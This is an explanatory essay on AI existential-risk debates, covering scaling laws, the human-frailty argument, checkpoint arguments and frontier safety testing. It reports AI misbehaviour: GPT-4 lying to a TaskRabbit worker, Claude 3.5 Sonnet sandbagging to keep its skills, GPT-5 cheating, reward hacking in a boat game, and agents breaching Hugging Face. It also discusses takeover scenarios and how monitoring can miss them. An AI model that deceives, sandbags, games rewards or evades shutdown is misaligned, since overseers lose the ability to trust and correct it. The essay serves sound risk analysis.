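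### The reversed sign

In 2019 a small accident at OpenAI combined two of the risks on Dietterich and Horvitz's list, a programming error and a machine that does exactly the wrong thing competently. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a particular style, such as a cheerful one. They used a method that later became standard for chatbots:

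1. The language model writes four continuations of a passage, and a paid human labeler picks the best.
2. The researchers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the labelers' choices. It gives any continuation a score.
3. A program repeatedly adjusts the language model so that it writes continuations with higher scores.

The third step has a well-known weakness. A language model can drift into strange text that happens to score well, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for departing from the original GPT-2. If *x* is the opening passage and *y* the continuation, the program maximised:

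R(*x*, *y*) = r(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y*|*x*) / ρ(*y*|*x*)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability the adjusted model gives the continuation, ρ is the probability the original model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large for text that the adjusted model produces much more often than the original did.

Somebody reorganising the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole formula would normally produce gibberish, because it would turn the penalty for unnatural text into a bonus. But the bug also reversed the penalty separately, so the penalty's two reversals cancelled out. In effect, the program now maximised −r while still keeping the text natural. If, to use invented numbers, a cheerful ending had scored 2 and an obscene one −5, they now scored −2 and 5.

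The labelers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model therefore quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening passage was. The researchers were asleep while this happened and discovered it only after training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". It suggested a remedy from Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the assembly line, since a similar mechanism could have let a labeler stop the training.

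At first sight, this is purely human error. In Reason's terms, the bug was a slip, and the missing cord and the unattended training run were latent conditions. Ordinary precautions, such as an automatic test or somebody on night duty, would probably have caught the bug. Nobody outside the project seems to have been harmed.

The outcome also depended on the system's ability. The same slip in a program that could not write coherent English would have produced harmless nonsense. GPT-2 wrote fluently, and the reward model had learned fairly well what people disliked, so the kind of mistake a single character can cause made a working system do the opposite of what it was meant to do. Engineers are used to bugs that make software fail, but this one left the software's abilities intact. Although this is only one incident with a small model, it gives a concrete reason to expect a given slip to do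 more damage as models improve.

The rest of the project shows that misalignment can arise without any slip. Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles, and 98% of the sentences in its summaries were copied straight from the article. The labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people 84% of the time. They had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are quick to check. The code worked as intended, but the model learned what the labelers rewarded rather than what the researchers wanted.

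OpenAI had met a similar problem in 2016 with a boat-racing game. The researchers rewarded an agent for points, assuming that a high score meant racing well. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same targets, and it scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. One can call the choice of reward a human mistake in planning rather than execution. Checking more carefully for errors in execution would not have prevented it, and nobody knows how to write down a reward that captures everything people want.

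### Scaling laws

In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that language models improved predictably when developers simply made them bigger and gave them more data and computing power. Details of a model's design, such as its number of layers, mattered little by comparison. This finding did the most to undermine "decades away", because Ng and Brooks had both assumed that AI would need new ideas before it became much more general.

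They measured improvement by the loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next in a text. When data and computing power are plentiful, the loss L depends on the number of parameters N according to a power law:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, where N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10^13

Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, so each doubling lowers the loss by 5%, and these reductions add up over many doublings. The largest model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters, for which the formula gives a loss of 2.30. For 175 billion parameters, the size of the model that OpenAI released later that year, it gives 1.60. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next word. The larger model should therefore typically give that word a probability of about e^(−1.60) ≈ 20%, compared with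 e^(−2.30) ≈ 10% for the smaller one. That is a large gain, because many different words could reasonably come next in most sentences.

Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for data and computing power, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. They saw no sign of the trends ending, but noted that improvement must eventually level off because the loss cannot fall below zero.

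A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to experiments, and it can be wrong. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the advice that had followed from the first one. According to Kaplan's group, a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about 5.4 times bigger and use only 1.9 times as much data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the DeepMind paper, fitted a new formula to more than 400 training runs:

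L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the amount of training text, and A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated. E is a floor that scaling cannot lower, because text is partly unpredictable. Under this formula, the same developer should make the model about 2.8 times as big and use 3.5 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the earlier error to extrapolating from models that had not finished training. The correction showed that developers had been wasting computing power on models too big for their data, so they could make faster progress without spending more.

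The laws have two limits that matter for the dispute. First, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the small exponents mean huge increases in computing power yield only modest reductions in loss, and that a law fitted in one range may not hold in another. Brooks's iPod example illustrates the danger of extrapolating. Second, the laws predict only the loss, so we can't use them to tell whether a model with a loss of 1.60 can do arithmetic, write a computer virus or deceive somebody.

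### GPT-3, GPT-4 and Hinton's change of mind

OpenAI tested the idea at scale with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that Tom Brown and colleagues described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They had trained it only to predict text, but it could translate, answer questions and write simple code when a user described the task or gave a few examples. It added two-digit numbers correctly every time, while a version with 13 billion parameters was right about half the time. People who tried to tell its short news articles from real ones were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

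This was awkward for the sceptics because it removed the obstacle they had considered most basic. Brooks had written in 2017 that machine learning needed special code, special data and a custom structure for each new problem. Ng, while at Baidu, had emphasised in a written answer, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, that almost all the value of deep learning came from supervised learning, in which people supply the right answer to each example. GPT-3 needed neither custom code nor labelled examples for most of its tasks. But it also made things up, became incoherent over long passages and failed at easy reasoning problems, so many researchers saw it as an impressive imitation of language with little understanding behind it.

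GPT-4, released in March 2023, was harder to dismiss. OpenAI reported that it scored around the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, compared with around the bottom 10% for its predecessor. Eric Martínez later argued that the comparison group included many people who had already failed the exam, and put GPT-4 nearer the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates. Even that was a big improvement over a model released only a few months earlier. OpenAI had also accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. The trend had continued over another large increase in scale, although the company acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict.

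Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three winners of the 2012 contest, was the most prominent person to change his mind. He left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He told the *New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and added, "Obviously, I no longer think that."

Hinton's reasoning, which he explained to *MIT Technology Review*, almost reversed Ng's from 2015. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections. Hinton estimated that GPT-4 had at most a trillion, yet knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He inferred that the algorithm that trains neural networks might be better than the brain's. Thousands of copies of a model can also learn different things and share them instantly, which people can't do. Ng had looked at how much text a machine needs, whereas Hinton looked at how much it can store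 in a given number of connections. Both observations were correct, but neither settles which kind of learner will be more capable. Ng's argument had been a reason to expect a long wait, but by 2023 machines had become very capable without first learning as efficiently as people.

Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, also expected faster progress. In 2023 he warned that superintelligence "could arrive this decade" and that nobody had a way to control it, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations on the campaign site If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. Yann LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, did not draw the same conclusion from these models. He thought systems trained mainly on text lacked any real understanding of the physical world and that researchers would need a different design.

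### Could GPT-4 survive on its own?

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let an outside non-profit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), test whether the model could escape human control by copying itself to new computers, acquiring money and other resources, and avoiding being shut down. Paul Christiano had founded ARC after working on the 2019 reward project.

ARC put GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The researchers then asked whether this system, starting with a small amount of money and a cloud computing account, could earn more, set up further copies and protect itself. They tested it on parts of this task, such as planning a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server and hiding its traces.

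ARC found the model ineffective at replicating and gathering resources by itself, though it completed some of the smaller steps. In one step that became famous, the model needed somebody to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and with a researcher's help it hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one and should invent an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

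Many retellings left out how much the researchers had done, including operating the website for GPT-4. The episode shows that GPT-4 could produce a useful lie when a task required one, but it does not show GPT-4 planning to escape. Its failure at the whole job is the more important result, and in March 2023 that failure supported the claim that the AI of the time could not cause an existential catastrophe.

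ARC's test was weaker support than it might have been. ARC had early versions of the model and could not train them further for the task, as a determined thief or a careless developer might. The final version could handle longer texts and solved some problems better, and OpenAI conceded that these improvements were relevant to what had limited the earlier versions. The tools were crude, and ARC had little time. A model's failure in such a test doesn't show that it would also fail with better tools, which anybody could build once the model was on sale.

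### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ...". More than 350 people had signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

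The statement ended the idea that only outsiders worried about extinction, but it gave no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen. A signatory could have thought the danger was fifty years away, or that terrorists with AI were more dangerous than AI itself. Etzioni had asked experts about timing and drawn a conclusion about danger. Readers of the statement could easily make the opposite mistake and assume that signatories who agreed about the danger also agreed it was near.

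Ng objected at once. He said the existential risks he thought about were the next pandemic, climate change and another asteroid, and that AI would be a key part of the solution to them. He concluded that anyone who wanted humanity to survive the next thousand years should want AI to go faster. This is a good reason to count AI's benefits, but it leaves open whether AI adds a risk of its own. Dafoe and Russell had answered a similar point in 2016 by saying that an engineer who studies meltdowns is not denying that nuclear power produces cheap electricity.

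A few days later Ng wrote that he was struggling to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction, and asked people who disagreed to explain it to him. He and Hinton discussed it and agreed that AI scientists needed to work towards a consensus on the risks, as climate scientists had done. But Ng was not persuaded, and by October he was telling the *Australian Financial Review* that large technology companies were encouraging the fear of extinction because they wanted regulation that would burden their open-source competitors. Some companies may well have had that motive, but it cannot explain the views of Hinton, who had given up his job at one of them, or of Bengio, who worked at a university.

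LeCun replied that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet. He thought it was too early to discuss making human-level AI safe before anybody had a basic design for a system as intelligent as a dog. His argument repeated the Mars argument from eight years earlier and had the same weakness, since it depended on having enough time to prepare once such a design appeared.

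Other critics thought the statement distracted from harm AI was already doing. An editorial in *Nature*, which Semafor later quoted, pointed to biased decisions, lost jobs and authoritarian governments' use of facial recognition, and called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. These harms were real, but whether they deserve more attention than extinction depends partly on how likely extinction is, which the editorial did not settle.

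On the day the statement appeared, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan published a reply. They doubted that rogue AI was the most urgent threat, and argued that the history of technology gave more reason to fear people who control a powerful tool and use it to gain wealth and power. Several signatories of the statement were among the people best placed to do that with AI.

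## The argument that human frailty is the real danger, from 2023 on

Some critics of the extinction statement worried less about how far away dangerous AI was than about the people who build, sell and use it. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* collected comments from ten academics for British journalists. Noel Sharkey, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield, said there was no existential threat and that the risks came mostly from "the Natural stupidity of believing the hype". His examples were the inaccurate and prejudiced systems that police forces, courts and employers had adopted. Maria Liakata, who studies language processing at Queen Mary University of London, agreed that extinction deserved discussion but blamed the most severe risks on human shortsightedness, such as automating jobs with no plan for retraining the workers.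 Christian Schroeder de Witt of Oxford said the real threat was abuse of AI by "incompetent or malicious users", rather than misalignment.

*How Much Should You Freak out About AI?* (2023), by the philosopher Michael Huemer, applied this view to extinction. Huemer thought humanity's biggest problem was "human alignment". He argued that if a cheap and widely available technology could wipe out humanity, somebody would deliberately use it, so we are lucky that nuclear weapons are expensive and difficult to make. Murderous people undoubtedly exist, unlike killer computers, which are hypothetical.

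Huemer also doubted that a machine would destroy humanity by itself. Killing everyone would take a complicated plan that countered everything people did to survive, and a bug would be very unlikely to produce such a plan in a program without real desires. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the software failed to brake and the backup driver was not watching the road, but the car was not carrying out a plan to kill her. Even a machine with bad desires would start at a huge disadvantage to people. Huemer argued that a genius in a locked cell can't outwit the guard, and that the chess program AlphaZero would lose to Magnus Carlsen every time if it began without a knight.

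The chess examples don't help Huemer much. Versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, have since beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting a knight down. And although AlphaZero has no desires in Huemer's sense, it reliably finds the few winning sequences of moves, whatever its opponent does. But Huemer accepted that even a small chance of extinction justified research on AI safety.

By 2026 the argument was common in the press. In Arab News' *The real danger isn't AI, it's human stupidity*, Rafael Hernandez de Santiago of the Gulf Research Center called most of the harm blamed on AI "a magnification of human flaws". Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, was more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill one another. Hiltzik (2026), in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, told readers to worry about the humans behind the machines.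 Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, argued that rogue AI does not exist, only AI that somebody forgot to turn off or wasn't watching.

A military near miss illustrates these writers' argument. *The Real Danger Of AI* (Johnstone, 2026) relayed a CNN report that an AI-assisted intelligence report had wrongly described a Chinese ship as carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. US aircraft were apparently already in the air to attack the ship when human intelligence exposed the mistake. As in the Cold War alarms, a machine supplied false information and people corrected it in time. Officers' belief in that information was enough to bring two nuclear powers close to a clash, even though the machine was not superintelligent.

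### The argument in five steps

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the reasoning behind such remarks so that they could test it. They define frailty very broadly. It includes mental limits such as forgetfulness and bias, moral failings such as selfishness and recklessness, and the collective failings of organisations. It therefore covers both human error and misuse. In slightly simplified form, the argument runs:

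1. AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce the existential risk from AI by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. Therefore, people can reduce the existential risk from AI in this way.
4. There are good reasons to reduce those frailties even if AI poses no existential risk.
5. If steps 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios in which a superintelligent AI takes over.

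**Conclusion:** There is little need to devote significant resources to those scenarios.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise. Most disagreement is about whether frailty is always necessary, whether people can reduce it enough, and whether the conclusion about resources follows.

### Is frailty always necessary?

Swoboda and colleagues imagine researchers around the world each doing sensible work whose results combine into something dangerous. AI systems might also make some of the advances themselves, so no person takes the decisive step. An advocate can reply that somebody should have checked how the results would combine, and that handing research to machines without checking it is careless.

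In *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung relies on causes that are harder to blame on carelessness. Dung expects that incentives and coordination problems will lead people to build AI capable of disempowering humanity, if such AI is possible, and that giving it the right goals will be a hard technical problem. A company that stops while its rivals continue may only give them the lead, so each company can have good reason to continue even though the result could be disastrous for everybody. This could be called a collective frailty, but removing the incentive would take an agreement or a law rather than wiser managers.

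The premise that human frailty is the real danger becomes trivial if every counterexample is counted as frailty. *Fear humans not artificial intelligence*, the 2016 article, describes an AI in charge of the US nuclear arsenal. The president orders the system to stand down, but it treats the president's shaky voice as evidence of coercion and launches anyway. The article still blames human incompetence. If a machine disobeying a correct order counts as a human failing, nothing could count as a machine failure.

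Advocates can avoid this by counting only neglected precautions that would have worked, but then the premise is no longer obviously true of every possible catastrophe. For example, a careful team might train a system that has the wrong goals and have no test that would reveal them.

There is also a moral reason for using the broad definition. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute objected that treating AI itself as the risk draws attention away from the companies that make it. This is a good argument about accountability, but it doesn't show what needs to be fixed.

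### Can people reduce it enough?

Gyges thinks the problem is easy to remedy by making people watch what they are doing, as airlines, pharmacists, banks and power plants already do. Aviation is an encouraging precedent. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague calculated that one passenger died for about every 350,000 boardings of commercial flights between 1968 and 1977, but only one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Better aircraft, automatic warnings and stricter procedures made pilots' mistakes less common and less deadly. This is probably the best reply to anyone who thinks human nature makes the problem hopeless, because people's errors can be caught even if people don't become wiser.

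But airlines learned much of this from crashes, and Swoboda and colleagues argue that humanity would probably get only one chance with a superintelligent AI. People can learn some of the same lessons from smaller accidents. Gyges says that companies have mostly watched their AI more closely since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and that this is why there hasn't been another big incident. Four months is too short to tell whether Gyges is right. Experts also disagree about what to watch for. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Hinton and LeCun assess the danger so differently that at least one camp of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong about it.

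Malice is harder to manage than carelessness, because a single malicious person could be enough to cause extinction. To use invented numbers, if everyone with access to an extinction technology had a one in ten million chance of using it in a given year, the yearly risk would be 0.001% with 100 such people and about 63% with ten million (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^(10⁷)). Halving everyone's malice would reduce the larger risk only to 39%, so keeping the technology scarce would help far more. Huemer's argument is therefore partly about capability, since murderous people have always existed but would become an existential threat if a sufficiently destructive technology became widely available.

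### Does the conclusion about resources follow?

Swoboda and colleagues consider the last premise the least obvious, since society can work on frailty and takeover scenarios at once. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give the best reply in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (*Noema*, July 2023). They argue that attention is finite, since governments can pass only so many laws, and that people sensibly spend little on deflecting asteroids because other problems are more pressing. Precautions can also conflict. Restricting the release of open models might help prevent a rogue system, but it could make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

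These trade-offs are real, but there is little evidence that concern about extinction has crowded out other work. In September 2024 California's governor signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

A more basic problem is that general improvements in human behaviour may miss the failings that matter most. Arab News' columnist recommended digital literacy for all citizens, which would help people recognise a fabricated video but would not help an engineer notice that a model behaves well only during tests. To find out which human failings could let a powerful system escape control, researchers have to study how it might escape, and they would neglect those scenarios if they followed the conclusion.

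### The checkpoints argument

Other sceptics accept that superintelligence may arrive with bad goals, but expect people to have several chances to stop it. Richards and colleagues gave the fullest version of this argument. They wrote that one species drives another to extinction by competing with it for resources, hunting it or altering its environment, and that none of these applies to AI today. People supply AI with its energy, chips and cables. A superintelligence would presumably understand this and try to preserve humanity, which it would need as much as we need oxygen-producing plants. Before it could do without people, somebody would have to automate mining, shipping, chipmaking and the construction of power plants. At each major step, people could see the danger and intervene.

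Swoboda and colleagues list five checkpoints: building a superintelligence at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving the superintelligence access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down once it becomes a threat. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, relied on the last checkpoint in 2016 when he asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI exterminating them and start "turning these computers off". He later came to see AI as an existential risk, mainly because of misuse.

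AI's dependence on people is the most persuasive part of the argument. No automated economy exists, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software, so an AI that could plan ahead would have a strong reason not to kill everyone soon. But it might only have to wait. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to a sceptical report from the American think tank RAND, points out that an AI that had escaped human control would be in no hurry. Richards and colleagues could answer that waiting is risky for the AI, since people would meanwhile be running its power supply and might regain control.

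Even an AI that needed human workers would not have to preserve humanity's freedom, or most of humanity. People need plants for oxygen but have still cleared about a third of the world's forests. If an AI kept a workforce under permanent control, that would be an existential catastrophe in the broad sense, though not extinction. An AI's need for workers also doesn't protect against a person who uses AI to design a virus, or against a system too crude to consider its own survival. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that flawed AI could contribute to millions of deaths, for example if a government connected it to nuclear weapons.

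Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints after superintelligence would work. A superintelligent system could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. They find the decision whether to build it a more promising checkpoint, but it works only if developers recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months, but none did.

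RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes a model of how AI could erode human agency, developed by the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon. If people hand over decisions gradually, there may be no single step that looks like the moment to stop, and people may also become worse at recognising that moment. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*, a 2023 essay that dismissed extinction scenarios as science fiction, warned that people who leave judgements to algorithms slowly lose the ability to make them.

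Having several checkpoints is also less reassuring if the same pressures undermine all of them. Suppose people have a 50% chance of missing each of five checkpoints. If the chances are independent, they miss all five about 3% of the time. Now suppose there is a 20% chance of an international race in which people miss each checkpoint 90% of the time, and that otherwise they miss each one 40% of the time. The average for a single checkpoint is still 50%, but the chance of missing all five rises to 13%:

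0.2 × 0.9⁵ + 0.8 × 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.126

### How errors and capability multiply

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, told a panel that AI threatens to be "an amplifier for human stupidity", because machines could make the same kinds of mistakes as people, only faster and in larger quantities. A simple model shows why this makes it hard to call human error the greater danger. Let *N* be the number of serious errors that people make with AI each year, and *p* the chance that one of them becomes an existential catastrophe. If the errors are independent, the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When that risk is small, it is roughly:

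yearly risk ≈ *N* × *p*

The numbers in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity.

| Serious errors each year | Chance that one becomes a catastrophe | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% |
| 5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0005% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1% |
| 5 | 1 in 1,000 | about 0.5% |

With weak systems, ten serious errors a year add a risk of only about 0.001%. If more capable systems make each error a thousand times more dangerous, the risk rises to about 1%, even though people are as careful as before. Halving the number of errors would still leave the risk at 500 times the original. To get back to 0.001% through care alone, people would have to make a thousand times fewer serious errors, or one a century. By comparison, aviation took about half a century to become 39 times safer.

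Both sides can find support in this model. If *N* were zero, the risk would be zero, so frailty is a necessary condition, as advocates of the frailty argument say. But all of the increase in risk comes from *p*. The reversed sign at OpenAI in 2019 was a small example of capability making a slip worse. Engineers can also lower *p* without making anyone more careful, for instance by limiting what an agent can reach or making it easier to stop.

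The model leaves out a lot. Some serious errors are more dangerous than others, and errors aren't independent, since thousands of copies of one AI system can share a fault. *N* and *p* also affect each other, because capable AI may catch some of its users' mistakes but may also lead them to stop checking. People may learn from near misses, which would lower both numbers over time. The model also covers only catastrophes that begin with an error. It omits the risks from misuse and from systems that escape control even when everyone follows good practice, and reducing errors would do little about either.

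### Why counting causes cannot settle it

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) tried to record the supposed causes of AI risks in *The AI Risk Repository*. The March 2026 edition of this MIT project contains 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. The researchers sorted 1,480 of these risks by whether people or an AI system caused them through a decision or action. They attributed 42% to AI and 38% to people, and classed 21% as either unclear or arising from the interaction between the two.

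This near tie shows that the frameworks mention the two kinds of cause about equally often, not that the two are equally dangerous. Each entry counts once, so a risk of plagiarism has the same weight as a risk of a pandemic. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture likelihood, severity or interactions between risks, and that assigning a risk to either people or AI is a simplification. The percentages also change with the collection. According to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, the first version attributed 51% to AI and 34% to people.

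Incident counts are better in one respect, because they record events that have happened. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* shows that the proportion of reported incidents attributed to people rather than AI has increased every year since 2021. The kinds of incident involved make this weaker evidence for the frailty argument. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of the incidents, and in one count 329 of the 426 incidents involving malicious use were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Over the same period, the share due to AI's lack of capability or reliability fell. Fraudsters had much better tools and were probably no more dishonest than before, so growing AI capability can increase the share of harm that a database attributes to people.

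In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how severe each risk might be. The survey ran over three rounds in late 2025, and the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. On a severity scale from 1 to 5, "dangerous capabilities" and "competitive dynamics" (companies or states racing one another and releasing unsafe AI as a result) shared the highest average, 3.49. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took further precautions. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, which is far below an existential catastrophe. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm through misuse, misalignment and accidents, so the answers can't show whether the experts were more afraid of people or machines.

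## Measuring how far AI is from dangerous capability, 2023 to 2025

Expert opinion cannot replace testing a particular model for dangerous capabilities. After ARC's trial of GPT-4, the leading companies began to promise such tests for their most powerful models. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Both documents set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, named in advance, at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. A company with such a policy had to show that its models had not yet reached a threshold, rather than simply assert it.

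### The first thresholds

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASL) on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of 2023, which might give dangerous information, but not much more than a search engine would. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or could act autonomously to a limited degree. Anthropic promised to pause if its models reached a level before the safeguards for that level were ready.

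OpenAI graded its models as low, medium, high or critical for hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion and kept just two levels. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" model could open new ones. OpenAI gave a "Critical" rating for hacking ability in late 2026. Severe harm meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a model could pass either threshold without being an existential risk.

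Anthropic's threshold for weapons shows how a company can turn a vague fear into a test. By 2025, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. To test Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, compared with 63% for those who could also use the model.

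Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. On 22 May 2025 it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had used them. These included extra programs that monitored conversations and blocked help with such weapons, and limits on how fast data could leave Anthropic's servers, to make the model harder to steal. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

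A good written plan is far from a working weapon, and neither decision shows that AI could have ended civilisation in 2025. But both companies had stopped relying on the claim that their models were too weak to be dangerous by this one route to catastrophe. The companies also set the thresholds, ran most of the tests, judged the results themselves and could change the rules. OpenAI's 2025 revision allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

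### The inability argument in six premises

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Six British industries use them. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, worked out what one would look like for AI, starting with the inability argument. It needs more premises than "the model failed our tests":

1. A red team, whose members play the part of attackers, has identified ways in which users or the AI system could cause a catastrophe if nothing restrained the system.
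2. The team has designed safer "proxy tasks", and a system that fails these tasks could not carry out those plans.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after its developer trains it to do them.
4. This training reliably brings out whatever relevant ability the system has.
5. The system will go on failing for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding dangerous plans, compared with real attackers and with the system itself.

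**Conclusion:** The system cannot cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.

Testing directly whether a model can build a biological weapon would be dangerous, so testers need proxy tasks. A developer might check whether the model can answer more than half of a set of questions about how to develop such a weapon. To test whether a model could support itself and spread on the internet, testers might ask it to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay.

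The argument includes premises about training because a model that completes a task has the ability, while one that fails may have been given a badly worded request or poor tools. ARC could not train GPT-4 for the tasks it set in 2023, so the model's failure at them did not satisfy the third premise.

A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiplication problems and a document from which it could learn that a high score would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic skills. It got 34% right, compared with 99% when it had a reason to do well. Clymer and colleagues warn that a sufficiently advanced system might resist the training that should reveal its abilities. If so, the fourth premise would fail, and the system's results might look the same as a harmless system's.

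Testers have some ways to check whether a model is failing tests on purpose. METR, a non-profit that grew out of the ARC team behind the GPT-4 test, evaluated GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. It used AI to review the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate failure, and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist on how it had trained and tested the model. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), deliberate underperformance was unlikely, although the review also caught GPT-5 cheating many times. Reviewing the reasoning is sensible, but it works only while a model's written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

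Even a sound test result can go out of date. People who download an open model can train it further, and asking models to reason step by step greatly improved their performance without changing the models. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to show a margin of safety by also testing models on easier versions of each task. GPT-2 fails even very easy versions, so no plausible improvement in tools would make it dangerous. A newer model that fails only the hardest version might pass it with next year's tools.

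Clymer and colleagues rate the inability argument as potentially strong but weak in scalability, meaning that it stops working for very powerful systems. They reason that an AI able to automate half of all cognitive work could probably make money and copy itself on the internet. The argument therefore works best for systems that are less useful than the ones companies are spending money to build. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also predicts that the argument will stop working as systems become more powerful, and adds that the stakes will be higher by the time developers need a different one.

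If a system could cause a catastrophe when unrestrained, the next argument for its safety is control, meaning that the safeguards around it are good enough to prevent one. These safeguards only work if staff keep the model's files secure, maintain the monitoring and respond to its warnings. Human error therefore matters more once the inability argument has failed.

### How to measure a time horizon

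A margin of safety needs a scale. METR proposed one in March 2025, the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describe the method:

1. Researchers collect self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can check.
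2. They pay skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow attempt does not distort much.
3. They run an AI agent on every task several times.
4. They fit a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each length of task.
5. They find the length at which the curve passes through 50%.
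6. They repeat this for many models and plot the results against the models' release dates.

The curve in the fourth step is a logistic curve in the logarithm of the task's length. If *t* is the length and *h* is the horizon, it has the form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

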